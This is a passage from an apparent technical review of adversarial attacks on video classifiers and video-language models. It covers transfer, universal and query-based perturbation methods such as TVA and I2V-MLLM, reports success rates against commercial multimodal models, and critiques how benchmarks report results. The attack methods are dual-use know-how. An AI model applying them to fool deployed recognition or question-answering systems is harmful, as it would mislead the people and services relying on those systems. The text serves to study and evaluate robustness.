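| Inception-v3 | 71.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 100% | 13.0% |
| I3D | 60.5% | 53.5% | 42.7% | 33.6% | 100% |

When the attack was made for a GRU model and used on an LSTM model, it succeeded on 64.4% of videos in 2021, compared with 92.4% in 2018. If the stated reading is correct after all, the 2021 figure is 79.3%, still 13 percentage points lower. The tests were small, and the percentages are consistent with as few as 66 videos in 2018 and 115 in 2021, but a gap of 28 points is too large to put down to chance.

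The most obvious explanation for the gap is the number of altered frames, because altering 20 gives the attack far more influence than altering seven. The choice of videos can't explain it. Mu and colleagues tested transfer only with videos that had already fooled the source, which is why their diagonal is 100% throughout. That selection should raise the other rates, if anything.

Both matrices also overstate how easily an outsider could transfer an attack between recurrent models. In the 2021 test, the three recurrent models all took their features from the same Inception-v3 network, so an attacker with access to one already knew most of the structure of the other two. Perturbations made on the recurrent models succeeded on only 7% to 8% of videos against I3D, which shares none of this structure.

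DeepSAVA had a higher rate than Sparse in 18 of the 20 pairs of different models and tied with it at 100% in the other two. Its rate from GRU to LSTM was 85.3%. But Mu and colleagues did not fix the size of the perturbations in this comparison. In a separate one-frame test on the recurrent model, DeepSAVA's average perturbation was larger than Sparse's in both the $l_{2,1}$ norm (0.071 against 0.054) and SSIM loss (0.058 against 0.043). DeepSAVA may therefore transfer better partly because its perturbations are larger.

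### Averaging over time-shifted copies

A perturbation often fails to transfer because the attack exploits details peculiar to the surrogate. For video, one such detail is which frames the model relies on. *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2022) ranked the frames of 400 Kinetics-400 clips by their importance to six classifiers, a larger and a smaller version of each of three designs (NL, SlowFast and TPN).

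They measured each frame's importance in three ways: by blacking out the frame and recording how much the classifier's error rose, by replacing it with the average of its neighbours, and by using the gradients in the network's final convolutional layers.

The rankings from different designs had little in common. With blacked-out frames, their correlation was 0.06 to 0.13, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Two versions of the same design also agreed weakly, at 0.19 to 0.28, so this measure is probably noisy. The gradient-based measure shows a clearer difference, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.74 within a design and −0.02 to 0.24 between designs.

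The proposed remedy, temporal translation, prevents the attack from depending on the exact position of each frame. It computes the gradient for many shifted copies of the clip and averages the results:

$$g=\sum_{i=-L}^{L} w_i\; S_{-i}\Big(\nabla\,\ell_{CE}\big(J(S_i(X+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big)$$

Here $S_i$ shifts every frame by $i$ positions, and frames that leave one end of the clip re-enter at the other. $S_{-i}$ then shifts the gradient back to line up with the original frames. The weights $w_i$ give small shifts more influence. With $L=7$, each step averages 15 gradients.

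With a budget of 16 colour steps, the method had an average success rate of 61.6% on Kinetics-400 and 48.6% on UCF101. It also improved other attacks. Adding it to a ten-step attack with momentum, which carries part of each gradient into the next step, raised the average success rate on Kinetics-400 from 40.6% to 63.5%.

The order of the frames seems to matter, not just the averaging. When Wei and colleagues replaced the small shifts with random ones, the success rate fell from 65.6% to 58.1% for the one-step version and from 43.4% to 23.3% for the ten-step version. But the gain from temporal translation depends on the surrogate. With the larger TPN model as the surrogate, one-step temporal translation beat the plain one-step attack by less than one percentage point against the larger SlowFast.

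These results are probably somewhat optimistic. Wei and colleagues chose a shift length of 7 after testing lengths from 1 to 9 on the same victim models used in the main tests. A real attacker could not choose it this way without querying the victims. The averages also include the smaller version of the source model, which was easy to fool at every shift length. Each step of the method takes 15 times as many gradient computations as a step of the plain attack.

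### Starting from an image model

I2V, from 2022, uses an image network as the surrogate for attacking video models. An image network is easier to obtain than a video model, and it does not process changes over time, so the attack cannot rely on how the surrogate handles them. I2V alters each frame to change the image network's internal features as much as possible, then submits the frames as a video. This may work because video models also have to recognise objects and textures, and some of them, such as I3D, start with filters taken from image networks.

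Unlike V-BAD, I2V does not use queries to correct the perturbation. Huang and colleagues tried I2V on the four video question-answering models, with the image network CLIP as the surrogate, and it succeeded on 35.8% of questions on average. This is at least twice the transfer rate of the gradient attacks built on one of the video models.

Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting, in which those gradient attacks exploit features specific to one video model. Part of the difference also comes from which frames each attack alters. I2V alters every frame, while the gradient attack altered only the frames that its source model sampled, and another model may sample different ones. Copying the perturbation to the neighbouring frames raised the transfer rate of the attack built on Video-LLaMA from 17.3% to 21.6%. I2V reached 35.6% on the same three victim models, so the unaltered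 frames account for only a small part of the gap.

Their own attack, I2V-MLLM, uses an image model that also processes text. It works in three steps:

1. It divides the video into short segments and takes the first frame of each, which amounts to 30% of all frames.
2. It perturbs these frames so that their features point in a different direction from those of the clean frames, as measured by cosine similarity. It also moves them away from the features of a caption that describes the video correctly.
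3. It copies each perturbation to every frame of its segment.

This attack averaged 58.0% with BLIP-2 as the surrogate model. Without the third step, the average was 32.7%, which shows how much an attacker loses by not knowing which frames the victim will sample. The attacker also needs the test questions and their correct answers, because the captions come from them. A version built on the model LLaVA uses no captions and still averaged 47.9%.

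Two other methods take into account how frames relate over time. BTC, by Kim and colleagues (2023), also relies on image models but makes the features of neighbouring frames less alike. Neighbouring frames normally look almost the same, so a video model may depend on that similarity. BMTC (2025) mixes background material into the clip while building the perturbation and adds a constraint that keeps the attack consistent over time.

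Tests on still images provide good evidence that mixing helps attacks transfer. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 transfer attacks and tested them under shared conditions in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. One attack, Admix, blends a small portion of another picture into the image before computing each gradient. It succeeded on an average of 53% of images against 12 models other than the surrogate, compared with 33% for the momentum attack it builds on. These results do not show how much BMTC gains from backgrounds in particular, or from its temporal constraint.

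### Attacks on video foundation models

Many current systems start from a foundation model, a large network trained on general video, which developers adapt to their own task. Some developers freeze its weights and train only a new output stage, while others also adjust the weights, which is called fine-tuning. If the foundation model is public, an attacker can study it without knowing what the finished system does.

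*From Pretrain to Pain*, first released in 2025, presents an attack for this situation named TVA. It needs neither the labels nor the training data of the victim's task, because it works entirely on the foundation model's features. Let $z_t$ be the features of clean frame $t$ and $\hat{z}_t$ those of the altered frame. The attack increases the sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{L1}+\mathcal{L}_{con}+\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(1-\cos(\hat{z}_t,\hat{z}_{t+1})\big)$$

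The first term is the absolute difference between the clean and altered features. The second is a contrastive term that grows when an altered frame resembles its own clean version less than it resembles other frames. The comparison runs both from clean to altered frames and from altered to clean. The third term grows when consecutive altered frames become less alike, much as in BTC.

The main test uses temporal action detection, in which a model finds the actions in a long video and marks where each begins and ends. The score, mean average precision (mAP), runs from 0 to 100 and rewards correct labels at the correct times. With a budget of 8/255 and four gradient steps on the foundation model VideoMAE, the strongest version of TVA reduced the mAP of the detector AdaTAD from 53.2 to 3.1 on the THUMOS14 dataset. The paper calls this a fall in accuracy, but mAP is neither accuracy nor an attack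 success rate.

AdaTAD is also closely related to the surrogate, because its developers fine-tuned it from VideoMAE. Even a basic iterative attack on VideoMAE's features cut AdaTAD's score to 21.1, and the best earlier method in the comparison cut it to 14.2. The other three detectors use VideoMAE with frozen weights, so the attacker has an exact copy of most of each victim. TVA cut all three scores to below 1. The experiment shows that a public foundation model can make the systems built on it vulnerable to attack, but it provides much less evidence about victims built on other models.

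An ablation shows which terms matter. The table gives the average mAP of the four detectors, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Terms in the objective | Basic iterative attack | With momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Feature difference only | 10.98 | 9.93 |
| Plus frame-to-frame term | 9.90 | 9.07 |
| Plus contrastive term | 4.00 | 1.42 |
| All three | 3.32 | 1.23 |

The contrastive term accounts for nearly all of the attack's added effect. The video-specific part, breaking the continuity between frames, lowers the score by about one point at most. Simple processing also weakens the attack. AdaTAD still scored 24.7 when the defender jittered, dropped, smoothed and resampled frames.

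The researchers then attacked models that answer questions about videos. TVA's advantage over simpler methods depended heavily on the pair of models. With the encoder LanguageBind as the surrogate and Video-LLaVA as the victim, TVA succeeded on 42.1% of questions across 20 tasks, compared with 29.5% for the best alternative. With the encoder SigLIP as the surrogate and LLaVA-NeXT as the victim, TVA's success rate was 52.8%, only slightly higher than the momentum attack's 51.5%.

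The paper also tests TVA on action recognition questions for two commercial models, using SigLIP as the surrogate. TVA succeeded on 48.8% of questions for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 33.3% for GPT-5 mini, at a budget of 16/255, twice that of the other tests. These are the paper's most realistic results, since the attacker did not have these models' encoders. But they are based on at most 100 videos, which leaves a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and the paper does not report success rates for random noise or a simpler attack on the same models. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models.

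### One perturbation for many videos

A universal perturbation saves the attacker from computing a new one for every video, and it can work on live footage that the attacker cannot see in advance. The attacker optimises it on a set of training videos and tests it on others. In 2018, Wei and colleagues fooled their recurrent classifier on all training videos and on 95.2% of test videos with one such perturbation. They do not report the perturbation's size, so the result does not show how much larger a universal perturbation must be than one made for a single video.

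Other experiments suggest that attacks are much less effective when one perturbation has to work on many videos. In the flickering attack by Pony and colleagues, the universal perturbation was about 15 times as large as those made for single videos and still worked less reliably. This is because a universal perturbation has to exploit a weakness that most videos share, rather than whatever makes a particular video hard to classify.

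An attack that works on new videos may still fail on new models. The 95.2% result in the 2018 test comes from videos the classifier had not seen, but the attacker had the classifier's weights throughout. In tests by Pony and colleagues, a universal flicker built on a closely related network fooled the target model less often than one built on the target model. BTC is designed to work on both new videos and new models by building universal perturbations on image models.

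The best evidence for newer video models comes from Xia and colleagues' textures, which also have to work on unseen videos. The textures succeeded far less often than the 2018 perturbation, but a texture covers only part of one object, so the lower success rate does not show that newer models resist universal noise better.

### What a fair transfer test needs

A transfer test should include victim models that are unrelated to the surrogate. In the 2026 review by Wang and colleagues, a momentum attack built on the convolutional network ResNet-50 fooled another convolutional network, VGG-16, on 57.9% of images but a vision transformer on only 14.5%. An average over several victims therefore depends on how many of them resemble the surrogate. The review's averages include ResNet-50 itself, which raises the momentum attack's average from 33.1% to 38.3%.

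Each victim model also has to classify the clean videos correctly, or its ordinary errors will count as successful attacks. The basic recurrent network that Mu and colleagues attacked had a training accuracy of 65%. Unless they removed the videos it already misclassified, about a third of the sample could have counted as successes without any attack. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2022 tests of temporal translation by using only clips that all six models classified correctly.

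Two attacks with the same limit on how much a colour value can change still have unequal budgets if they alter different numbers of frames, or if one computes a single gradient per step and the other computes 15. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting how much computation an attack uses. They also advise saving altered images in an ordinary format before testing them, because some studies test fractional colour values that an image file cannot store. For video, the equivalent is to save the altered clip and decode it again.

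New methods should be compared with strong baselines that use suitable settings. When Wang and colleagues tested image attacks under the same protocol, several newer ones transferred worse than an older method, VMI-FGSM, which suggests that their original papers had compared them with weak competitors. A method that works well elsewhere can also fail because nobody adapted it. BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the picture, was one of the better image attacks in the review, but in the tests in *From Pretrain to Pain* it lowered AdaTAD's score only from 53.2 to 52.5. BSR may not suit video, or it may have needed more than four steps, and we can't tell which without a search for good settings.

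Researchers must not use the victim models to search for the attack's settings. They can use a separate group of models to choose the shift length, the layer whose features they disturb and the number of steps, then fix these settings and run the final test once on the victim models.

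## Why can published success rates not simply be set side by side?

A success rate depends on the test as well as the attack. Researchers choose the victim model's weights, the number of frames it receives and where in the video those frames come from. They decide how many videos to attack and whether to leave out those the model already gets wrong. They also set the perturbation budget, the point at which the attack stops and the maximum number of queries. Plinskiy and colleagues warn that reported robustness can reflect such choices as much as the model's behaviour.

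The settings differ widely even among black-box attacks on the same dataset. The table compares five studies, including *Efficient Robustness Assessment via Adversarial Spatial-Temporal Focus on Videos* (Wei, Wang and Yan, 2023), which introduced AstFocus.

| Study | Videos from UCF101 | Query cap, untargeted | Videos in the average query count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues (V-BAD) | 101 | 300,000 | successes only |
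| Li and colleagues (GEO-TRAP) | 101 | 60,000 | all |
| Yan and colleagues (SVA) | 100 | 30,000 | successes only, according to Wei, Wang and Yan |
| Wei, Wang and Yan (AstFocus) | 100 | 15,000 | all |
| Ramesh Babu and colleagues (two agents) | up to 30% of the dataset | 10,000 | unclear |

### Which videos count

Suppose a model classifies a share $a$ of clean videos correctly, and an attack fools it on a share $s$ of those. Its robust accuracy is then $a(1-s)$. If researchers also counted the model's original errors as successes, the attack's success rate would become

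$$s' = 1 - a(1-s)$$

Three models from VCR-Bench show how much this matters. The first two columns of figures are averages over the benchmark's attacks, and the last is calculated from the formula.

| Victim model | Clean accuracy | Success rate, original errors excluded | Success rate, original errors included |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSM | 63.1% | 54.9% | 71.6% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 84.1% | 66.0% | 71.4% |
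| R(2+1)D | 47.0% | 76.9% | 89.2% |

An attack's success rate depends on whether it counts videos that the model misclassifies without any attack. If these are excluded, the rate measures how often the attack changes a correct prediction, and TSM looks 11 percentage points harder to fool than VideoMAEv2. The two models are level if these videos are included, because the rate then measures how often the model is wrong under attack, and TSM makes more mistakes to begin with.

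Counting videos that the model already misclassified as successes is most misleading when the model is weak. The recurrent model that Yan and colleagues attacked classified only 34.6% of HMDB51 videos correctly, so with those errors counted, an attack that changed nothing would have had a success rate of 65%. They avoided this by attacking only videos that the model got right, as did the other four studies in the table.

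The accuracy of the attacked model can affect the result. Jiang and colleagues used V-BAD to attack an I3D model with 91.3% accuracy on UCF101 and a recurrent model with 76.3%. The untargeted attack needed 3,642 queries on I3D and only 784 on the recurrent model, but the targeted attack needed 60,687 on I3D and 84,294 on the recurrent model. The researchers suggest that low accuracy makes a model harder to push towards one chosen class, although the two models also differ in design.

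Models with the same name can also differ in accuracy. Wei et al. and Yan et al. both attacked LRCN, a recurrent model, using 16-frame clips from UCF101, but the model was 64.9% accurate in Wei et al.'s study and 75.4% accurate in Yan et al.'s.

The number of videos limits how precise a success rate can be. In the AstFocus study, AstFocus fooled C3D on 92% of HMDB51 videos and GEO-TRAP on 84%. The test had 50 videos, so the gap is four videos and could easily be due to chance.

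Some tests may also be smaller than their descriptions suggest. Wei, Wang and Yan state that they sampled 400 Kinetics-400 videos, but all 48 success rates they report for that dataset are multiples of 2%. A test on 50 videos would produce this pattern because each video would count for 2%, but the pattern would be extremely unlikely with 400.

### Frames that never reach the model

An altered frame has no effect if the model does not sample it. The recurrent model in the V-BAD study keeps one frame in five, so a single altered frame at a random position has only a 20% chance of reaching it. More generally, if a video has $T$ frames, the model samples $m$ of them and the attack alters $r$ at random, the chance that the model sees none of the altered frames is

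$$P(\text{none seen}) = \binom{T-m}{r}\Big/\binom{T}{r}$$

A model that samples 16 of the 300 frames in a ten-second video misses a single altered frame 95% of the time. If ten frames are altered, it misses all of them 57% of the time.

Many studies avoid this problem by sampling frames before the attack. Wei et al. and Yan et al. take 16 evenly spaced frames from each video and attack only those, so every altered frame reaches the model. Their success rates therefore apply to an attacker who knows which frames the model will use. The rates might be much lower if the altered frames were put back into the video and the model used a different sampling rule.

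Sampling also changes the measured sparsity of an attack. Altering one frame in a 16-frame clip gives a temporal sparsity of 93.75%. If the clip came from a 300-frame video, the sparsity over the whole video is 99.7%.

Two clips with the same number of frames can also be very different inputs. Sixteen consecutive frames cover about half a second and look nearly alike, while 16 frames spread across a ten-second video may show several stages of an action. An attack that relies on similarity between neighbouring frames may work on the first clip and fail on the second.

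The number of frames also affects the victim model's accuracy. Jiang and colleagues used 32 frames for UCF101 and HMDB51 and 64 for Kinetics-400. They attribute the gap between their I3D's accuracy and the originally published figures mainly to using fewer frames at test time.

Some systems average the scores of several clips, which can hide a successful attack on one of them. Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on each of ten clips, and an attack alters a frame that appears in only one. Even if the attack reduces that clip's probability to zero, the average is still 0.81 and the label stays correct. The same perturbation would count as a success in a test that used only the altered clip.

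### The choice of budget

In 2021, Mu and colleagues tested DeepSAVA and Sparse under fixed limits, and the results show how much success rates depend on the limit chosen. The table gives the success rates of one-frame attacks on I3D under two more limits.

| Limit on the change | Sparse | DeepSAVA, first frame | DeepSAVA, searched frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| $l_{2,1}$ of at most 0.09 | 41.8% | 54.4% | 93.7% |
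| SSIM of at least 0.96 | 10.1% | 51.9% | 96.2% |

Without its frame search, DeepSAVA succeeded 1.3 times as often as Sparse under the $l_{2,1}$ limit and five times as often under the SSIM limit. DeepSAVA's rate was nearly the same under both limits, so the gap grew almost entirely because Sparse succeeded less often under the SSIM limit. Each limit favours the attack that optimises the same measure. With a slightly looser $l_{2,1}$ limit of 0.1, Sparse caught up with DeepSAVA.

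The test does not establish that the two limits allow equally visible changes. Mu and colleagues based the SSIM limits on an image study that used 0.95. They based the $l_{2,1}$ limits on a different paper, in which changes with a score of 4 count as imperceptible, and divided that score by the 40 frames in a clip.

The number of videos is also uncertain. The paper gives a sample of 200, but the four Sparse and first-frame rates in the table are impossible with 200 videos and fit 79. With 79 videos, the gap between 41.8% and 54.4% would be ten videos, which could be due to chance. The gap under the SSIM limit would be 33 videos, which is too large to be due to chance.

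The victim model affects success rates as much as the budget does. On the recurrent model, Sparse succeeded at least as often as both versions of DeepSAVA under all four limits that Mu and colleagues tried. With the $l_{2,1}$ norm capped at 0.08, for example, Sparse succeeded on 55.7% of videos, compared with 48.6% for DeepSAVA on the first frame and 50.0% for DeepSAVA with the search. DeepSAVA was faster in these tests.

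### When the attack has to stop

In the main DeepSAVA experiments, Mu and colleagues limit the attack to 100 optimisation steps instead of setting a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. They reason that capping the steps also restrains the perturbation, because each step can change the video only slightly. But the same cap can affect two attacks very differently.

Sparse fooled I3D on 10.1% of videos with up to 100 steps, and on 60.0% with up to 500 steps and an $l_{2,1}$ limit of 0.1. Limiting how much an attack can change the video cannot make it more successful, so the extra steps probably explain the rise, unless another setting also changed. The success rate of DeepSAVA without the search rose only from 47.6% to 58.2%.

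Sparse probably gained more because it works more slowly. Its successful attacks within the 100-step cap took 44 steps on average, compared with 12 for DeepSAVA. In a separate test on I3D, DeepSAVA's success rate rose only from 50.0% after 30 steps to 52.9% after 100. The cap therefore had little effect on DeepSAVA but may have stopped Sparse before most of its successes.

A query cap affects black-box attacks similarly, and it also changes the average number of queries. The next table compares two tests of the same attacks on C3D and UCF101. The estimates for successful attacks assume that every failed attack used all the queries allowed.

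| Attack and test | Query cap | Success rate | Average queries, all videos | Estimated average, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEO-TRAP, Li and colleagues | 60,000 | 86.2% | 11,490 | 3,700 |
| GEO-TRAP, Wei, Wang and Yan | 15,000 | 75% | 7,045 | 4,400 |
| Motion-excited sampler, Li and colleagues | 60,000 | 81.6% | 14,336 | 4,000 |
| Motion-excited sampler, Wei, Wang and Yan | 15,000 | 62% | 8,132 | 3,900 |

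Both attacks averaged about 40% fewer queries per video in the second test, mainly because the lower cap reduced the number of queries spent on failed attacks. Successful attacks took roughly as many queries in both tests. The lower cap therefore made the attacks look more efficient but less effective.

### Averaging over successes only

Researchers also have to decide how to treat failures when they report the size of the perturbation. Mu and colleagues define an average absolute perturbation (AAP) that charges every failed attack the largest change allowed:

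$$\mathrm{AAP} = f\,\bar{D} + (1-f)\,D_{max}$$

Here $f$ is the success rate, $\bar{D}$ is the average distortion of the successfully attacked videos, and $D_{max}$ is the limit. Rearranging the formula gives the average for successes alone:

$$\bar{D} = \frac{\mathrm{AAP} - (1-f)\,D_{max}}{f}$$

For one-frame attacks on I3D with an $l_{2,1}$ limit of 0.1, the two averages put the attacks in different orders.

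| Attack | Success rate | AAP | Average over successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 11.2% | 0.092 | 0.029 |
| DeepSAVA, first frame | 48.8% | 0.086 | 0.071 |
| DeepSAVA, searched frame | 99.9% | 0.055 | 0.055 |

Sparse has the largest perturbation by AAP but the smallest when averaged over successful attacks only. Its AAP is rounded, so that average could be anywhere from 0.024 to 0.033, but the ranking is the same across that range.

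Neither average is a fair measure of how much the attacks change a video. About 97% of Sparse's AAP comes from the penalty for failed attacks, so it mostly reflects the attack's low success rate. It also depends on $D_{max}$, which is an arbitrary limit. If $D_{max}$ were 0.2, Sparse's AAP would rise to 0.181 even if the attacks produced the same videos.

The average over successes has the opposite problem, because the one video in nine on which Sparse succeeded was probably among the easiest to attack. The figures 0.029 and 0.055 therefore don't show which attack would change the same video less.

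On I3D, the reversal does not occur when distortion is measured as one minus SSIM. With a limit of 0.08, the average distortion of successful attacks is 0.071 for Sparse and 0.023 for DeepSAVA with the search. AAP is also higher for Sparse, at 0.079 compared with 0.023.

### A table from mixed sources

In 2025, Ramesh Babu and colleagues compared three versions of their two-agent attack with earlier attacks on four victim models. They state a cap of 10,000 queries, but six of the eight average query counts in their table for the Heuristic attack are higher, up to 14,160. This could not happen if every attack had stayed within the cap.

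This is because the figures come from the AstFocus study, where the cap was 15,000. The two studies share seven earlier attacks, including AstFocus itself. Across four models and two datasets, all 168 values for perturbation size, queries and success rate are identical. New runs could not have produced identical values, because the attacks use random noise and the researchers chose their test videos at random.

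This affects two comparisons from the 2025 paper. In one, V-BAD needs fewer queries than GEO-TRAP and the motion-excited sampler. In the other, the Heuristic attack does worse than V-BAD. Both are 2023 results from the team that designed AstFocus, so they do not independently confirm the AstFocus study.

The copied figures and the new ones also seem to count queries differently. Wei, Wang and Yan include failed attacks in their averages. For the two-agent attack, at least ten of the 24 averages are too low to include failures that used all 10,000 queries. On TSM and HMDB51, for instance, the version that blurs patches failed on 17% of videos. If each failure had used all 10,000 queries, the failures alone would have added 1,700 to the average, but the reported average is 921. Either the averages leave out failures or many failed attacks stopped early.

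Leaving failures out of the averages can change how the attacks rank. The table shows the untargeted results for TSM on UCF101, with failures removed from the older attacks' averages as before.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries as listed | Average over successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-BAD | 84% | 2,803 | 480 |
| AstFocus | 96% | 1,138 | 560 |
| Two agents, blur | 85% | 863 | 863 |
| Two agents, noise | 84% | 865 | 865 |
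| Two agents, dead pixels | 94% | 306 | 306 |

In the listed figures, the blur and noise versions need less than a third as many queries as V-BAD, but if the averages are read this way, they need almost twice as many. The dead-pixel version needs the fewest either way.

The victim models may also differ. Ramesh Babu and colleagues state that all their weights came from MMAction2, an open-source video library. Wei, Wang and Yan took their C3D weights from elsewhere because MMAction2 offered C3D weights only for UCF101. The C3D results may therefore come from two differently trained networks.

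The 2025 table also appears to contain copying errors. The MAP values for the two-agent attack on C3D with HMDB51 are 0.835, 1.824 and 1.016, the same as those for TSM. The success rates and query counts differ, so these are not the same experiments, and two different models are very unlikely to produce three identical averages. In a separate test of patch sizes, the values for C3D and TSM were close but not equal, at 1.22 and 1.32. The true C3D values may therefore be similar to those for TSM, but the table does not provide them.

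Another error concerns SVA, the reinforcement learning attack from 2020. The table lists it twice for C3D, once as "Sparse" and once as "SVAL", the name of a variant. For UCF101, the "SVAL" row gives a MAP of 2.44, 9,402 queries and a success rate of 63%. Yan and colleagues reported the same MAP and query count for SVA, but a success rate of 86%. The 63% matches SVA's temporal sparsity of 63.14%, so someone probably copied the wrong column.

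### One attack, four success rates

The copied results also differ from those in the papers that introduced the attacks. The Heuristic attack is the clearest case, because four groups tested it on C3D and UCF101.

| Test | Query cap | Success rate | Queries | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues (original) | none stated | 100% | 12,940 (median) | 3.03 |
| Yan and colleagues | 30,000 | 79% | 13,610 | 3.30 |
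| Li and colleagues | 60,000 | 70.2% | 5,206 | not reported |
| Wei, Wang and Yan | 15,000 | 30% | 14,160 | 6.30 |

The victim's accuracy does not explain the spread, since it was 85.88% in the first, second and fourth tests. The query cap cannot fully explain it either. In the original test, half of the attacks finished within 12,940 queries, so a cap of 15,000 should still have let at least half succeed.

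The definition of success may account for much of the rest. Because the Heuristic attack starts from a misclassified video, it can fail only if the perturbation still exceeds a set size limit when the queries run out. The MAP of 6.30 in the last row, which includes failed attacks and is about twice the original figure, would be consistent with this.

The third row is harder to explain. Li and colleagues set no perturbation budget for the Heuristic attack, reasoning that its sparse changes are less visible, and their cap of 60,000 queries was the highest stated. The attack still failed on almost 30% of videos. Those failed attempts must have ended well before 60,000 queries, because otherwise they alone would have raised the average to about 17,900.

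SVA's results also vary. Its success rate against C3D on UCF101 was 86% in the original paper but 42% in the AstFocus study. The AstFocus study allowed half as many queries and used an agent that had finished training, whereas the original agent keeps learning from the victim model's responses during the attack. Li and colleagues left SVA out of their comparison because they could not reproduce its published results.

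V-BAD succeeded on every video in its original untargeted tests, but on only 72% to 92% in the AstFocus study. The AstFocus study's lower cap of 15,000 queries probably explains only part of the gap. In the original tests against I3D on HMDB51, V-BAD needed 1,152 queries on average, so at most 8% of those attacks can have taken more than 15,000. In the AstFocus study, it failed on 22% of HMDB51 videos with C3D and 28% with SlowFast. Most of those failures must come from the different victim models or from other settings.

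## How can attacks be compared on equal terms?

A fair comparison runs two attacks on the same model and the same videos, under the same limits, and changes nothing except the attack.

A shared test for attacks on video classifiers arrived late. *A Large Scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models* (Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues, 2023) compared six classifiers on 90 kinds of disturbance, but these imitated changes that happen in real footage, not attacks. In 2026, Plinskiy and colleagues published VCR-Bench, which is, to their knowledge, the first open-source benchmark to test video classifiers, attacks and defences together.

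### How VCR-Bench works

VCR-Bench is a software framework with interchangeable parts: 30 classifiers, 14 attacks and 10 defences. All the defences alter the video before the classifier receives it. Some rotate or blur the frames, while others use a diffusion model to remove the perturbation.

The main tests use one fixed set of 100 videos, drawn at random from Kinetics-400. Frame sampling is deterministic, so a model receives the same frames in every run. White-box attacks are limited to an $l_\infty$ perturbation of 8/255. Iterative attacks get 20 iterations with white-box access and 200 with black-box access. Each model keeps its own preprocessing, so inputs are identical for all attacks on the same model but may differ between models.

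For every video, the software records the label before and after the attack, the distortion, the running time and the memory used. It also saves the settings and the random seed so other researchers can repeat the run.

The success rate is calculated only over videos that the model classifies correctly without an attack, so robust accuracy should equal clean accuracy × (1 − success rate).

ActionCLIP, a model that matches videos with text, has a clean accuracy of 66.91%, and attacks on it have an average success rate of 72.38%. Multiplying its clean accuracy by the attacks' average failure rate gives 0.6691 × 0.2762 = 18.48%, the robust accuracy in the published table. The same formula gives the robust accuracy of the other 18 models in the table to within 0.01 percentage points.

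The agreement confirms the definition but is not an independent check of the data. A test on 100 videos can only produce whole percentages, so a clean accuracy of 66.91% must come from a different number of videos or an average over several runs. The robust accuracies may therefore have been calculated by multiplying the other two columns instead of counting videos.

### Which models held up

The published results cover 19 of the 30 models. These five show the range, with each figure averaged over the attacks:

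| Victim model | Clean accuracy | Success rate | Robust accuracy | MSE | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAdaFormer | 80.0% | 49.5% | 40.4% | 15.7 | 18.9 |
| TSM | 63.1% | 54.9% | 28.5% | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| UniFormerV2 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 27.0% | 10.4 | 12.5 |
| ActionCLIP | 66.9% | 72.4% | 18.5% | 8.5 | 20.0 |
| AMD | 77.8% | 72.6% | 21.3% | 7.5 | 11.0 |

A model that is more accurate on clean videos can still be easier to fool. UniFormerV2 classifies more clean videos correctly than any other model tested, but the attacks fool it more often than they fool TSM, which is much less accurate.

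TAdaFormer has the lowest attack success rate and by far the highest robust accuracy. Plinskiy and colleagues suggest that the way it adapts its processing over time makes attacks less reliable. They also infer from the high MSE that successful attacks on it need more visible changes.

The 20-iteration limit is another possible explanation. Attacks on TAdaFormer used 18.9 iterations on average, so many probably stopped because they reached the limit. A failed attack that reaches the limit also tends to leave a larger perturbation than one that stops early, which would raise the MSE. Running the attacks for longer would show whether TAdaFormer is robust to them or just takes more iterations to fool.

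Averaging over attacks also hides large differences between them. Without a defence, five of the seven attacks in the second published table succeed on 87% to 93% of videos, and the other two on only 10% to 13%. Even if the five strong attacks succeeded on every video, the average success rate would be only about 75%. Adding another weak attack would lower the average and make every model look more robust.

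### What defences change

The published results cover six of the ten defences. The next table gives success rates for five attacks, averaged over the models. MI-FGSM is I-FGSM with momentum. The Korhonen and Zhang attacks originally targeted software that scores image quality. This version of the Zhang attack uses the similarity score LPIPS.

| Attack | No defence | Crop and resize | Gaussian blur | Frame shuffling | Rotation |
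|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 93.0% | 87.5% | 92.5% | 92.8% | 79.4% |
| MI-FGSM | 89.5% | 78.1% | 86.0% | 88.0% | 67.5% |
| Zhang, with LPIPS | 93.0% | 87.7% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 84.2% |
| Korhonen | 87.5% | 24.5% | 49.1% | 66.3% | 16.8% |
| StAdv | 9.6% | 3.9% | 8.6% | 8.8% | 7.7% |

As a defence, rotation cuts the Korhonen attack's success rate from 87.5% to 16.8%, but the Zhang attack's only from 93.0% to 84.2%. Rotation hardly changes the order of the attacks, with the Korhonen attack fifth of seven either way, but it changes the gaps between them a great deal. The Korhonen attack trails I-FGSM by less than six percentage points without a defence and by 63 with rotation.

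A second version of the Zhang attack uses the similarity score DISTS instead of LPIPS, and it succeeds on only 12.6% of videos when no defence is used. The two versions may also weight the score differently, so DISTS is not necessarily the cause of the low success rate. Still, a single entry for "the Zhang attack" could not be interpreted without knowing which version was tested.

A defence can lower an attack's success rate without helping. Blur reduces StAdv's success rate from 9.6% to 8.6%, but robust accuracy also falls, from 67.0% to 61.8%, because blur makes the models misclassify more clean videos, which the success rate leaves out. Dividing robust accuracy by one minus the success rate gives a rough clean accuracy of 74% without a defence, 68% with blur and 69% with rotation. By this estimate, cropping and resizing barely lowers clean accuracy. Comparing defences therefore requires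 robust accuracy as well as the success rate.

### Adaptive and non-adaptive tests

The results also depend on whether the attacker took the defence into account. Let $f$ be the classifier and $P$ the defence that processes the video first. A white-box attacker can follow either of two gradients:

$$\text{non-adaptive: } \nabla_x\,\ell\big(f(x),y\big) \qquad\quad \text{adaptive: } \nabla_x\,\ell\big(f(P(x)),y\big)$$

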